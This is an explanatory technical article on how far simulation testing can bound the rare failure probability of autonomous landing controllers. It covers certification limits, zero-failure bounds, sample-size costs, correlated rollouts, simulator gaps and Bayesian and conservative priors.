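# Rare failures in autonomous landing: what simulation tests can show about them

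## What counts as a failed landing and how rare it must be

An automatic landing system flies an aircraft down its final approach and onto the runway without a pilot's hands on the controls. Airlines have used such systems since the 1960s, mostly for landing in fog. Drones, returning rocket boosters and planetary landers use related technology, usually with nobody on board who could take over. The controller is the software that reads the sensors many times a second and turns the readings into commands for the control surfaces and engines. Engineers traditionally derive a controller by hand from the equations of flight. A learned controller is a neural network trained by trial and error in a simulator.

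### From approach to ground roll

On the approach, an airliner usually follows the radio beams of an instrument landing system down a slope of about 3 degrees. Close to the ground, the controller raises the nose so that the aircraft sinks more slowly, a manoeuvre called the flare. *Failure Probability Analysis of an Automatic Landing System* (Mumm, Löbl and Holzapfel, 2016) examines a system in which a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, triggers the flare. In a crosswind, the aircraft approaches with its nose turned partly into the wind, at a crab angle, so the controller must also align the nose with the runway just before the wheels touch. After touchdown the nose comes down, and a system with the right equipment steers along the centreline until the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed. *AC 120-28D* (1999), for many years the American guidance on landing in very low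 visibility, puts that speed at around 30 knots.

Aviation documents call this last phase the "rollout", but in machine learning a rollout is one simulated run. Below, "rollout" means one simulated landing, from a random starting state to touchdown, crash or time-out, and "ground roll" means the phase on the runway.

A landing attempt can also end without a touchdown. If the speed, sink rate or distance from the intended path goes out of bounds, the Munich system breaks off the approach and climbs away, which is called a go-around. A go-around doesn't count as a crash, but a controller that broke off every gusty approach would be useless despite its good safety record. The rules therefore limit go-arounds separately. *AC 120-28D* calls for at least 95% of approaches that continue below 500 feet to end in a successful landing, and suggests flying about 100 approaches to check this.

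### The limits

Failure, in this field, means crossing a line that somebody has drawn in advance. Mumm and colleagues drew seven of them for a light aircraft on a runway 800 m long and 24 m wide. A landing fails if the aircraft touches down

- less than 60 m past the threshold, which is the start of the landing surface,
- more than 400 m past it, the middle of the runway,
- more than 8 m to the side of the centreline,
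- with the nose more than 10° up, which risks striking the tail,
- with more than 5° of bank, which risks striking a wing,
- sinking faster than 2 m/s, or
- with a crab angle above 5°, which loads the landing gear sideways.

One breach is enough. A landing that is perfect in six respects and banks at 6° is a failure.

They adapted these limits from the European rules for airliners, changing some values to suit a smaller runway. The current airliner version is in *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), part of the all-weather specifications (CS-AWO) of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It keeps the near limit of 60 m and sets the far limit at 823 m, where the touchdown zone lights end. The outer wheels must touch down within 21 m of the centreline of a 45 m runway. Two further limits cover structural load and bank angle. Crab angle has no separate limit but is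 accounted for through the sideways load on the gear.

A failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing the limits used to define failure. An airline that wants permission to use automatic landing records how its own aircraft perform. The *Operational demonstration form Auto Approach and Auto Land Performance* (2016) from AACK, Kosovo's civil aviation authority, lists the criteria for a successful landing. Some are vague (the sink rate must be "not excessive"), but the form sets the far limit for touchdown at 900 m. An airliner that touches down at 850 m therefore counts as a success on the form, even though it has landed past the limit that EASA uses for certification.

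### Failure probability and the conditions behind it

The failure probability, written f, is the chance that one landing breaks at least one of the limits. It also depends on where the landings come from. The operating distribution is the probability distribution of everything that varies between one landing and the next: wind, turbulence, sensor error, starting state, and for a real aircraft also its weight, its balance and the setting of its flaps. Write x for one complete set of such conditions, p(x) for its probability density, and I(x) for a function that equals 1 if the landing under x breaks a limit and 0 if it does not. Then

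$$f = \int I(x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

The controller and the limits determine I. The operating distribution supplies p, and someone has to choose it. Changing p changes f even if the controller stays the same.

The Munich simulation shows how much the assumed conditions can matter. Mumm and colleagues took their wind model from CS-AWO. The crosswind 20 feet above the runway followed a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 6.85 m/s, and the wind along the runway had a similar spread. They added gusts of up to 2 m/s near the threshold, an altimeter error of up to one foot either way, and some uncertainty about the extra lift a wing gains close to the ground. But for the evaluation they limited the mean wind to 5 knots (about 2.6 m/s). Under the full distribution, roughly seven landings in ten would meet a stronger crosswind. The probabilities they report therefore apply to fairly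 calm days, and the paper lists higher winds, further sensor errors and aerodynamic uncertainty as future work.

The tail of a distribution is its far, improbable part. A strong gust just before touchdown is a tail event, even further into the tail if it coincides with an altimeter error and an aircraft whose center of gravity is at the rearmost permitted position. Severe failures tend to occur in the tail. Errors in p also do the most harm there, because few people have good data on how often such combinations occur.

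The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* restricts the choice of p. It forbids an applicant to multiply a failure probability by the share of landings that use the automatic system. If crews switch the system on for one landing in a hundred, f is still the probability of failure on a landing that uses it.

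### How often and how badly

f is a frequency. It carries no information about what happens after the line has been crossed, and for the touchdown limits that can be very little. The FAA circular notes that an outer tyre 70 feet (21.3 m) from the centreline of a 150-foot runway is still 5 feet inside the edge. An airliner that lands with its outer wheels a foot beyond the limit has failed, and its passengers would probably not notice. An airliner that lands beside the runway has failed too. In a column of passes and fails the two entries are identical.

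Two controllers can thus have the same f but differ greatly in the harm they would do. For example, each might break a limit once in 100,000 landings, one by floating 10 m past the touchdown zone and the other by flying into the ground short of the runway. It would help to know the distribution of damage given a failure as well as f. That distribution is harder to estimate, because only failures provide information about it and they are rare.

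The pass/fail label also omits how close each successful landing came to the limit. Suppose one controller touches down between 300 and 500 m in all of its thousand rollouts, while another touches down at 815 m in several of its thousand. Neither fails against a limit of 823 m, but the distances show that the second came much closer to failing. EASA uses touchdown distances elsewhere, in its method for calculating how much runway an automatic landing needs. The method starts from the average touchdown point and adds three standard deviations, which can't be calculated from pass counts.

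The certification limits account for severity only roughly. A wing tip or engine hitting the ground before the wheels is worse than landing long, and the rules allow it a tenth as often.

### The certification figures

EASA gives an acceptable probability for each limit, in two versions:

| Limit broken | All conditions vary ("average") | One condition held at its worst ("limit") |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m past the threshold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
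| Touchdown more than 823 m past the threshold | 10⁻⁶ | not applicable |
| Touchdown more than 914 m past the threshold | not applicable | 10⁻⁵ |
| Outer wheels more than 21 m from the centreline | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Load above the structural limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

In the first column, every condition varies according to its own distribution, and the figure is an average over all of them. 10⁻⁶ means one landing in a million. In the second column, one condition, such as the aircraft's balance, sits at its most adverse value for every landing while the rest go on varying. The tolerated probability is ten times higher, since the situation is worse by construction. (Wind has a rule of its own, which ties the acceptable figure to how commonly airports report wind of that strength.)

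The second column is there because a controller can meet the average and still fail too often in one condition. If one landing in 10,000 takes place with the balance at its rearmost limit, and the controller breaks the lateral limit in one out of a hundred of those landings and in no others, the average probability is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶, which is just acceptable. But with the balance at that rearmost limit, the probability is 10⁻², a thousand times the permitted 10⁻⁵. EASA also allows the second column as the criterion for a single known runway, where slope and length are fixed.

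These figures apply to each limit separately, while f counts a breach of any of them. A controller that only just met every limit in the first column could have an f as high as the sum of the figures, 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, depending on how often a single bad landing breaks several limits. For the Munich aircraft, with seven limits at 10⁻⁶ each, f could be as high as 7 × 10⁻⁶.

In the United States, *AC 120-28D* had the same five average figures in 1999. The FAA issued AC 20-191 on 20 May 2026, and it now replaces the airworthiness part of the older circular. It keeps the five figures and a limit of 10⁻⁶ on straying more than 70 feet from the centreline during the ground roll. It also contains looser figures of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, which look like EASA's second column but cover landings on satellite guidance when an undetected fault, such as a satellite error, has corrupted the position signal.

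The practice of stating landing safety as a probability per landing is usually traced to Britain. A government research group there, the Blind Landing Experimental Unit, developed automatic landing for fog during the 1950s. When airlines wanted to use it on passenger flights in the 1960s, the authorities had to decide how safe it had to be. The target commonly quoted from that period is one fatal accident in ten million landings.

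Papers on automatic landing sometimes give the required range as 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸, but the European table and the American touchdown limits go only as far as 10⁻⁷. The 10⁻⁸ may come from an older edition of the rules, or from confusing touchdown performance with equipment failure, for which the figures are different and span a much wider range. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) allows a "fail-passive" system, one that leaves the aircraft in trim and on its path when it fails, to lose its automatic landing function below the height at which the crew must decide whether to land once in a thousand approaches, because the crew can still go around. *AC 120-28D* requires a malfunction that could prevent both a safe landing and a go-around to be "extremely improbable", on the order of 10⁻⁹, unless the system warns the pilot in time. The permitted frequency therefore falls by a factor of a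 million between a harmless breakdown and a lethal one, whereas the touchdown limits are mostly not graded by severity.

Learned controllers fail far more often than any of these limits allow. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) reports landing success of about 88% and 94% for two controllers, each trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method. The higher rate corresponds to an f of about 0.06. The comparison with airliners is loose, since a successful landing may not mean the same thing in both cases, but even a controller that succeeded 99% of the time would fail 10,000 times as often as a limit of 10⁻⁶ allows. At 94% success, a hundred rollouts will typically contain about six failures to study, whereas a controller that met the European table would more likely than not complete a hundred thousand rollouts without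 a failure.

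## What random simulated landings can and cannot show

The plainest test of a landing controller draws n rollouts at random from the operating distribution and counts the failures. Statisticians call this Monte Carlo simulation. If one rollout fails with probability f, it succeeds with probability 1 − f, and the chance that n independent rollouts all succeed is

$$P(\text{no failure}) = (1-f)^n$$

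If a controller fails in 1 of 100 landings, a test of 100 rollouts will contain one failure on average, but only about 63% of such tests will contain any failures, because the chance of none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The result is nearly the same for a failure rate of f = 1/1,000 and 1,000 rollouts, and for f = 1/n and n rollouts whenever n is large, because (1 − 1/n)ⁿ approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, as n grows.

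### The zero-failure bound

A clean test is therefore compatible with a controller that sometimes fails. How often it might fail depends on how unlikely a result one is ready to put down to luck, and the usual choice is 5%. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

$$n \ln(1-f) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

For small f, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so

$$f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

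If a controller completes N random simulated landings without a failure, the 95% confidence upper bound on its failure probability f is about 3/N. A controller with a larger f would have had less than a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure. After 100 landings without a failure, f could still be about 3% (2.95% without the approximation). Showing that f is below 10⁻⁶ at the same confidence takes about 3 million landings without a failure.

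Doctors know the formula as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, traces it to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley. The rule gives a surgeon who has operated on 100 patients without a certain complication the same upper bound on its rate as an engineer gets on the failure rate from 100 clean rollouts.

The 95% describes how often the test would reject a bad controller, not the probability that f lies below the bound. Calculating that probability requires a prior, as explained in "How the remaining uncertainty is expressed as a posterior".

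Rocket engineers use the same arithmetic at 90% confidence, which gives a bound of 2.3/n. Hanson and Beard, in *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification*, calculate that 852 runs without a failure support a failure rate below 0.27%, and 1,705 support a rate below 0.135%. A longer test can allow some failures. For the 0.27% requirement, one failure is acceptable in 1,440 runs and three in 2,473. Three failures in 2,473 runs is a rate of 0.12%, less than half the 0.27% limit, because the test has to allow for the chance that a less reliable system was lucky.

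A zero-failure test can also reject good controllers. A controller with f = 10⁻⁷, one-tenth of a 10⁻⁶ limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million rollouts. Longer tests that permit more failures make such rejections less likely. Hanson and Beard consider a design whose true failure rate is 0.20%, below the required limit of 0.27%. A test of 2,000 runs with at most two failures rejects it about 75% of the time. A test of 20,000 runs with at most 44 failures rejects it about 25% of the time, and a test of 200,000 runs with at most 509 failures almost never rejects it.

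### What an estimate costs

The bound is only a ceiling. Someone who wants to compare two controllers needs an estimate of f itself, which is much dearer. The obvious estimate is the share of rollouts that failed. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, work out how accurate it is. Score each rollout 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. One score has a variance of f(1 − f), and averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard deviation of the estimate, and dividing that by f gives the coefficient of variation c:

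$$c = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{nf}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{nf}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \approx \frac{1}{f c^2}$$

The expected number of failures is nf, so a coefficient of variation of 10% requires about 100 failures, however many rollouts that takes. At f = 10⁻⁶, it takes 10⁸ rollouts, 33 times as many as the bound requires. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) gives the same result as a rule of thumb, that a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ needs about 10ʳ⁺² simulations.

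| f | Clean rollouts to bound f at 95% | Rollouts to estimate f with c = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 100 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 1 billion |

Too few rollouts can make the estimate misleading as well as imprecise. Suppose f is 10⁻⁴ and the test has 1,000 rollouts. Nine tests in ten return an estimate of zero, and nearly all the others return 10⁻³, which is ten times too high. No test of that length can return the right value. Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, call plain Monte Carlo potentially "misleading" for rare failures.

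In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) simulated two designs of a rocket that lands upright in gusty wind and fails if it comes down more than 15 m from the centre of the pad. From 50 million plain runs, they estimated f as 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ for one design and 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ for the other. They then repeated the estimate ten times with fewer runs. The safer design got about 91,000 runs each time, enough for two failures on average, and the typical error was 105% of the true value. The other got about 71,000 runs, enough for 17 failures on average, and the typical error was 29%. The formula predicts errors of 69% and 24%, so plain sampling did somewhat worse than predicted, though ten repetitions are few.

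Their wind model used 100 random numbers for each flight, which didn't make plain sampling any worse. The great strength of plain sampling is that its accuracy depends only on n and f. As Beck and Zuev point out, it doesn't depend on how many conditions vary or on how irregular the region of conditions leading to failure is.

A test of 2,000 runs is too small to measure a failure probability near 10⁻⁶ directly. Hanson and Beard suggest fitting a curve to the simulated results, perhaps only to the most extreme tenth of them, and reading off where it reaches 10⁻⁶, though they warn of significant uncertainty. If none of the 2,000 runs fails, the test bounds f at 0.15%, and the extrapolation from there to 10⁻⁶ depends on the choice of curve. Another option is to change how the runs are drawn, as described in "Simulations that make failures more frequent". Löbl and Holzapfel (2015) did this in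 *Subset simulation for estimating small failure probabilities of an aerial system* for two airliners flying in close formation through turbulence, because they didn't consider plain simulation viable.

### Rare conditions

Two controllers can have the same f of 10⁻⁴ but fail for different reasons. One fails when gusts and sensor errors combine badly, which can happen in any weather. The other fails only in one condition, such as a particular kind of icing on a sensor, which occurs once in 10,000 landings and always makes it fail. Each has a 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, chance of completing 1,000 rollouts without a failure.

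The two controllers are very different for the people on board. Every landing with the first carries a small risk, whereas a landing in icing with the second is certain to fail, and so is the next aircraft's landing if it has the same software. As with the aircraft balanced at its rearmost limit, the average hides this, and so does a test that samples conditions at their natural frequency. Icing occurs in one rollout in 10,000 on average, so a test of 1,000 rollouts will probably miss it, and a test needs about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

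If someone suspects the icing beforehand, a single rollout with it switched on is enough to expose the fault. This is a good reason for EASA's practice of holding one condition at its worst value. Showing at 95% confidence that a controller fails less than once in 100,000 landings in the icing takes 300,000 rollouts without a failure, all with the icing switched on. It would take 3 billion random rollouts to include that many with the icing. But EASA's method works only for conditions that someone has thought of.

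The second controller's f rises and falls with the icing. At an airport where it occurs once in a hundred landings, f is 1%.

### Rollouts that resemble one another

All the formulas so far assume that the rollouts are independent. Simulation campaigns often break that assumption for convenience. Suppose a team has 100 recorded wind histories and flies 100 rollouts through each, varying only the sensor error. That makes 10,000 rollouts, but those that share a wind history tend to succeed or fail together. If ρ is the correlation between two rollouts in the same group and m is the size of a group, the variance of the estimated f grows by a factor of

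$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 10.9. The 10,000 rollouts then provide about as much information as 920 independent ones (10,000/10.9). If none of the rollouts failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be roughly 0.33% instead of 0.03%.

It is easy to see why if one asks what could produce such a correlation. Suppose a few wind histories are bad ones, in which a tenth of all landings fail, and the rest are harmless. That gives a ρ of about 0.1. A hundred rollouts in a bad history will almost certainly reveal it, so what matters is whether any of the 100 histories is bad. If none is, up to 3% of all wind histories could still be bad, and a tenth of 3% is an f of 0.3%. (Other patterns with the same ρ give somewhat different bounds. The factor is exact for the variance but only a guide for the bound.)

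A less obvious form of dependence comes from quantities that are fixed in reality but unknown. Hanson and Beard separate these from quantities that vary between flights, such as the wind. Their example is the lift moment coefficient, which describes how the air tends to turn the vehicle. Its value hardly changes from flight to flight, but nobody knows it exactly before the first flights. A simulation that draws a new value for every run averages over many possible vehicles, only one of which will exist. Suppose one possible value in a thousand makes the controller fail in 1% of landings. The simulated f is then 10⁻⁵, but the real vehicle either doesn't have this problem or has an f of 1% on every flight. To handle several such quantities, Hanson and Beard propose building separate models of an unusually sluggish and an unusually lively vehicle, and running the whole set of simulations on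 each.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that no statistical test could establish the reliability that life-critical software needs.

1. A life-critical system may fail with a probability of about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ at most in a mission of one to ten hours.
2. Software does not wear out. A program gives a right or a wrong answer to each input, and its failures are random only because the world supplies the inputs at random. Failure can therefore count as an event with a small, constant probability per input.
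3. Testers who look only at inputs and outputs have to run the system until it fails at least once, and preferably several times. With n copies running side by side, r failures take an average time of μr/n, where μ is the mean time to failure.
4. No mathematical model can make up for missing test time, because testers can check the model's assumptions only where failures are frequent enough to observe.

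A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in ten hours means a mean time to failure, μ, of 10¹⁰ hours. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. If testers wait for three failures so that they can distinguish a good system from one ten times worse, the same 10,000 copies would need an average of 342 years.

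Most of the paper defends the claim about models. One kind of model extrapolates from the history of repairs. In Butler and Finelli's example, an experimental program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A line through these points predicts that 23 repairs would be enough, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

Another kind of model relies on redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails with a probability of 10⁻⁵ an hour and they fail independently, two fail together with a probability on the order of 10⁻¹⁰ an hour. If the true rate of joint failure is 10⁻⁷ an hour, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions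 of one program on a million inputs and found that joint failures were far more common than they would be if the versions failed independently.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the reliability levels one can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, partly disagrees. He argues that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

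### Cheap simulators and what they leave out

It looks possible to run enough simulated landings. If each rollout takes 10 seconds of computing, 3 million take 30 million seconds, or about 8 hours on 1,000 processor cores. On the same cores, the 10⁸ rollouts needed for an estimate with 10% error at f = 10⁻⁶ would take 12 days, and a bound of 10⁻⁹ per landing would take just under a year. Sinha and colleagues simulated 50 million rocket landings, which shows that runs on this scale are practical.

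Butler and Finelli considered tests that run faster than real time but expected little from them, since a flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second and checking each answer often takes longer than producing it. They also assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of the system. Neither obstacle is now serious for testing landings against touchdown limits, because checking a rollout means comparing a handful of numbers with the limits, and running another copy of the simulator takes only computing time.

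But the infeasibility argument was about systems tested under actual operating conditions, and simulated landings take less time and effort because they drop that requirement. They bound the failure probability of the simulated aircraft only. Suppose one real landing in 100,000 meets a hazard that the simulator lacks, and fails because of it. The real failure probability f is then at least 10⁻⁵, whether the simulator has produced 3 million clean rollouts or 3 billion. Showing that all such hazards together occur in fewer than one landing in a million requires evidence from outside the simulator. If that evidence came from counting real landings, it would take 3 million clean ones, or 82 years for a fleet that makes 100 a day. The infeasibility argument therefore applies to the simulator too, and I think it is much harder to answer there.

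A small error in the operating distribution can cause a large error in the estimated probability of a rare failure. A controller that fails only when the crosswind exceeds 4.89 standard deviations will fail about once in a million landings if the wind follows a normal distribution. If the real wind has a spread 10% wider than the model's, the failure probability f is nearly nine times as high. The same 10% would raise a failure probability of 5% only to about 7.5%. Sinha and colleagues assume that the distribution of conditions is known, and warn that a gap between the simulated and real distributions could lead to overconfidence. Hanson and Beard recommend very large numbers of runs only if the model and its uncertainties are right, since otherwise "we are just playing with incorrect statistics". "Accidents that the simulations had left out" describes cases where the model or its uncertainties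 were wrong.

### A changed controller needs a new count

Test results apply only to the version of the controller that was tested. Retraining the network may fix old failures but introduce new ones, so the old version's clean rollouts put no bound on the new version's failure rate. Rerunning the same scenarios helps check a repair, but the engineers designed the repair with those scenarios in view, so a new bound requires fresh random draws.

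Testing repeated versions weakens the bound, even when each test uses new random draws. Suppose a team tests one version after another with 3 million rollouts each and releases the first that has no failures. If every version has an f of 10⁻⁶, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. Doubling the test to 6 million rollouts per version lowers the chance that any of the 20 passes to about 5%.

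## How the remaining uncertainty is expressed as a posterior

The zero-failure bound is based on how often a test would catch a bad controller. But someone deciding whether to fly the controller usually wants to know how probable it is that f is small, given n rollouts without a failure.

Bayesian inference can express the remaining uncertainty about the failure probability f, but it needs a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the engineer knew about f before the test. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior at each value of f by the probability of the observed results given that value, then rescales the product so that it adds up to 1. The result is the posterior. Both distributions describe somebody's knowledge of f, which is itself a fixed property of the controller, the limits and the operating distribution.

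### Updating on passes and failures

For pass/fail results, the convenient prior is a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to fᵃ⁻¹(1 − f)ᵇ⁻¹. If k of n independent rollouts fail, the probability of that result is proportional to fᵏ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and the product is

$$f^{a-1}(1-f)^{b-1}\times f^{k}(1-f)^{n-k} = f^{a+k-1}(1-f)^{b+n-k-1}$$

The posterior is another Beta distribution, Beta(a + k, b + n − k), so updating adds the k failures to a and the n − k successes to b. The posterior mean, (a + k)/(a + b + n), is also the probability that the next landing will fail.

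Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, under which every f between 0 and 1 is equally likely. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* adopts it, and contrasts a controller that has landed safely 10 times out of 10 with one that has done so 200 times out of 200. Both have a success rate of 100%. The posterior is Beta(1, 11) for the short test and Beta(1, 201) for the long one. After 10 landings the mean of f is 8.3%, and f lies below 24% with a probability of 95%. After 200 landings the mean is 0.5% and the corresponding limit 1.5%. If the job requires an f of at most 5%, the probability that the controller meets the requirement is 43% after 10 clean landings and 99.997% after 200. (Rules for approving a controller on such a figure, and the effect of checking it repeatedly during the test, come up in "An experiment with learned landing controllers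 and 100 rollouts".)

With a uniform prior and no failures, the posterior probability that f is at most x is

$$P(f \le x \mid n \text{ clean}) = 1-(1-x)^{n+1}$$

which is the zero-failure formula with one extra rollout. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, compared the two methods on the number of miles a self-driving car must drive without a fatality. The answers differed by one mile. This is why people so often read a classical 95% bound as a 95% probability and come to no harm. The reading is correct for one particular prior.

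The simple update also assumes that the rollouts are random draws from the operating distribution. Methods that sample differently need different posteriors. "Simulations that make failures more frequent" covers the posterior for subset simulation, and "Searching for failures and mapping where they occur" covers the one for surrogate models.

### One in a million after 100 clean rollouts

The uniform prior gives a probability of one half to an f above 50%, and one in a million to an f below 10⁻⁶. Few engineers would describe a controller that way, even though the prior looks neutral. A common alternative is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which puts more weight near 0 and 1. Its counterpart for failure rates is the usual choice in risk assessment, according to Paulos, Tirone and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Critical Systems Using Python and Time Simulations*.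 An engineer who strongly trusts the design team might choose Beta(0.01, 1), which makes an f below 10⁻⁶ very likely before any testing.

The probability that f is at most 10⁻⁶ then develops as follows:

| Prior | Before the test | After 100 clean rollouts | After 1 million | After 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 63% | 95% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.06% | 1.1% | 84% | 99% |
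| Beta(0.01, 1) | 87% | 92% | 99.8% | 99.99% |

After 100 clean rollouts, the three posteriors give answers ranging from one in ten thousand to more than nine in ten, depending on the prior. The chance of 100 clean rollouts is 99% if f is 10⁻⁴ and 99.99% if f is 10⁻⁶. Because these chances are so similar, the test hardly changes the relative probability of the two values, and the posterior keeps the prior's shape in this region. The test is much more informative about high values of f. If f were 10%, fewer than one in 30,000 such tests would be clean, and all three posteriors nearly exclude it.

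The choice between the uniform and the Jeffreys prior makes little difference to the 95% upper limit on f, which is 2.9% with the uniform prior and 1.9% with the Jeffreys. But the posterior probability that f is below 10⁻⁶ differs between them by a factor of more than 100. The results begin to override the prior for that probability only when the number of rollouts approaches a million.

### An even chance of as many again

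Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the same difficulty in terms of future operation. They considered a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing, and an observer who starts with no opinion about its failure rate. For this observer, the probability that the program runs for a further time t without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

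After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of another t hours without failure is one half when t equals t₀. For example, an observer must see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds to a billion more.

The version for landings takes one line. If f were known, the chance of m more clean landings would be (1 − f)ᵐ. Averaging this over the posterior from a uniform prior and n clean landings gives

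$$\int_0^1 (1-f)^m\,(n+1)(1-f)^n\,df = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 100 clean landings, a uniform prior on the failure rate gives a 50.2% chance that the next 100 will also be clean, and a 9% chance that the next 1,000 will be. The Jeffreys prior gives about 71% and 30%.

The even chance of another 100 clean landings is an average over controllers that could have produced the first 100. A controller with an f of 1% could have done so, but it has only a 37% chance of making another 100 clean landings. Controllers with a much lower f have a better chance.

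Littlewood and Strigini saw only one way around this problem, which is to hold strong beliefs about the system's reliability before testing it. In one of their examples, the system must have a median time to failure of a million hours, but the testers have time for only a thousand hours of testing. They would essentially have to believe before they began that the system met the million-hour requirement.

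### Stating only part of a prior

A complete prior such as Beta(0.01, 1) assigns a probability to every interval of f, however narrow, and nobody has evidence for all of those probabilities. An engineer might be able to defend a single statement, such as "I am 90% confident that f is at most 10⁻⁷". Conservative Bayesian inference uses only that statement in place of a complete prior, and gives the lowest posterior confidence that any prior consistent with it would produce. Bishop and colleagues developed the approach for software in 2011, and Strigini, Zhao, Salako and others have since extended it.

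Suppose the requirement is that f be at most 10⁻⁶, the engineer has made the statement above, and all n rollouts have finished without a failure. To find the worst case, consider every prior distribution consistent with the engineer's 90%.

1. The 90% has to lie between 0 and 10⁻⁷. The sceptic puts all of it at 10⁻⁷, where a clean test is least likely, so that the clean test lends the good values of f as little support as possible.
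2. The other 10% has to lie above 10⁻⁷. Any of it between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ would still meet the requirement, so the sceptic puts it above 10⁻⁶. Among those values, a clean test is most likely just above 10⁻⁶, and that is where all of it goes.
3. Only two possible values of f remain, and Bayes' theorem gives the confidence C that the requirement holds:

$$C = \frac{0.9\,(1-10^{-7})^n}{0.9\,(1-10^{-7})^n + 0.1\,(1-10^{-6})^n}$$

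For a million rollouts, the two powers are 0.905 and 0.368, so C is 0.814/(0.814 + 0.037), or about 96%. For 100 rollouts, both powers are almost exactly 1, so C is 90.0008%, barely above the prior of 90%.

Written as odds, the result is easier to use:

$$\frac{C}{1-C} \approx 9\,e^{0.9\,n/10^6}$$

The 9 comes from the prior odds (90 to 10) and the exponential from the test. With this 90% prior confidence, reaching a worst-case confidence of 95% takes about 830,000 clean rollouts, compared with 3 million under the classical bound. With a prior confidence of 50% it takes 3.3 million, and with 10% it takes 5.7 million. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. For 95% confidence that the cars cause no more fatalities per mile than human drivers do, the classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor with 90% prior confidence that the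 cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, and one with 10% needs 476 million.

However, testing can't support a stronger claim than this assessor's original statement. If the requirement were 10⁻⁷, the worst-case confidence would stay at 90% however many tests were run, because the sceptic could put the remaining 10% of the probability just above 10⁻⁷, where no test could distinguish it from the rest. For any stricter requirement, the worst-case confidence would be zero.

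*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much an innocent-looking prior can contribute unnoticed. Salako and Muhammad consider a program that must have a 99% probability of handling its next 46 demands without failure. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 clean demands are enough. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of f (divided in one setting at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴) and took the worst case over all priors sharing those probabilities. The requirement rose to 46,861 clean demands. Moving the upper dividing line to 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁵ changed it to around 40,000. The uniform prior had saved about nine-tenths of the testing, entirely because of its smooth shape inside the three ranges, for which nobody had offered any evidence.

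### When the question changes or a rollout fails

No single worst-case prior works for every question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that using the worst-case prior for one question to answer another always errs towards optimism.

The landing example shows how large the error can be. The probability that the next landing fails is the posterior mean of f. A sceptic would no longer put the doubtful 10% just above 10⁻⁶, since such rare failures barely raise the mean. After 100 clean rollouts, the mean is highest when that 10% is placed near an f of 1%, which is high enough to raise the mean and low enough that 100 clean rollouts are not very surprising. The probability of failure is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 2,500, which is about 2,000 times the 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ given by the prior from the previous calculation.

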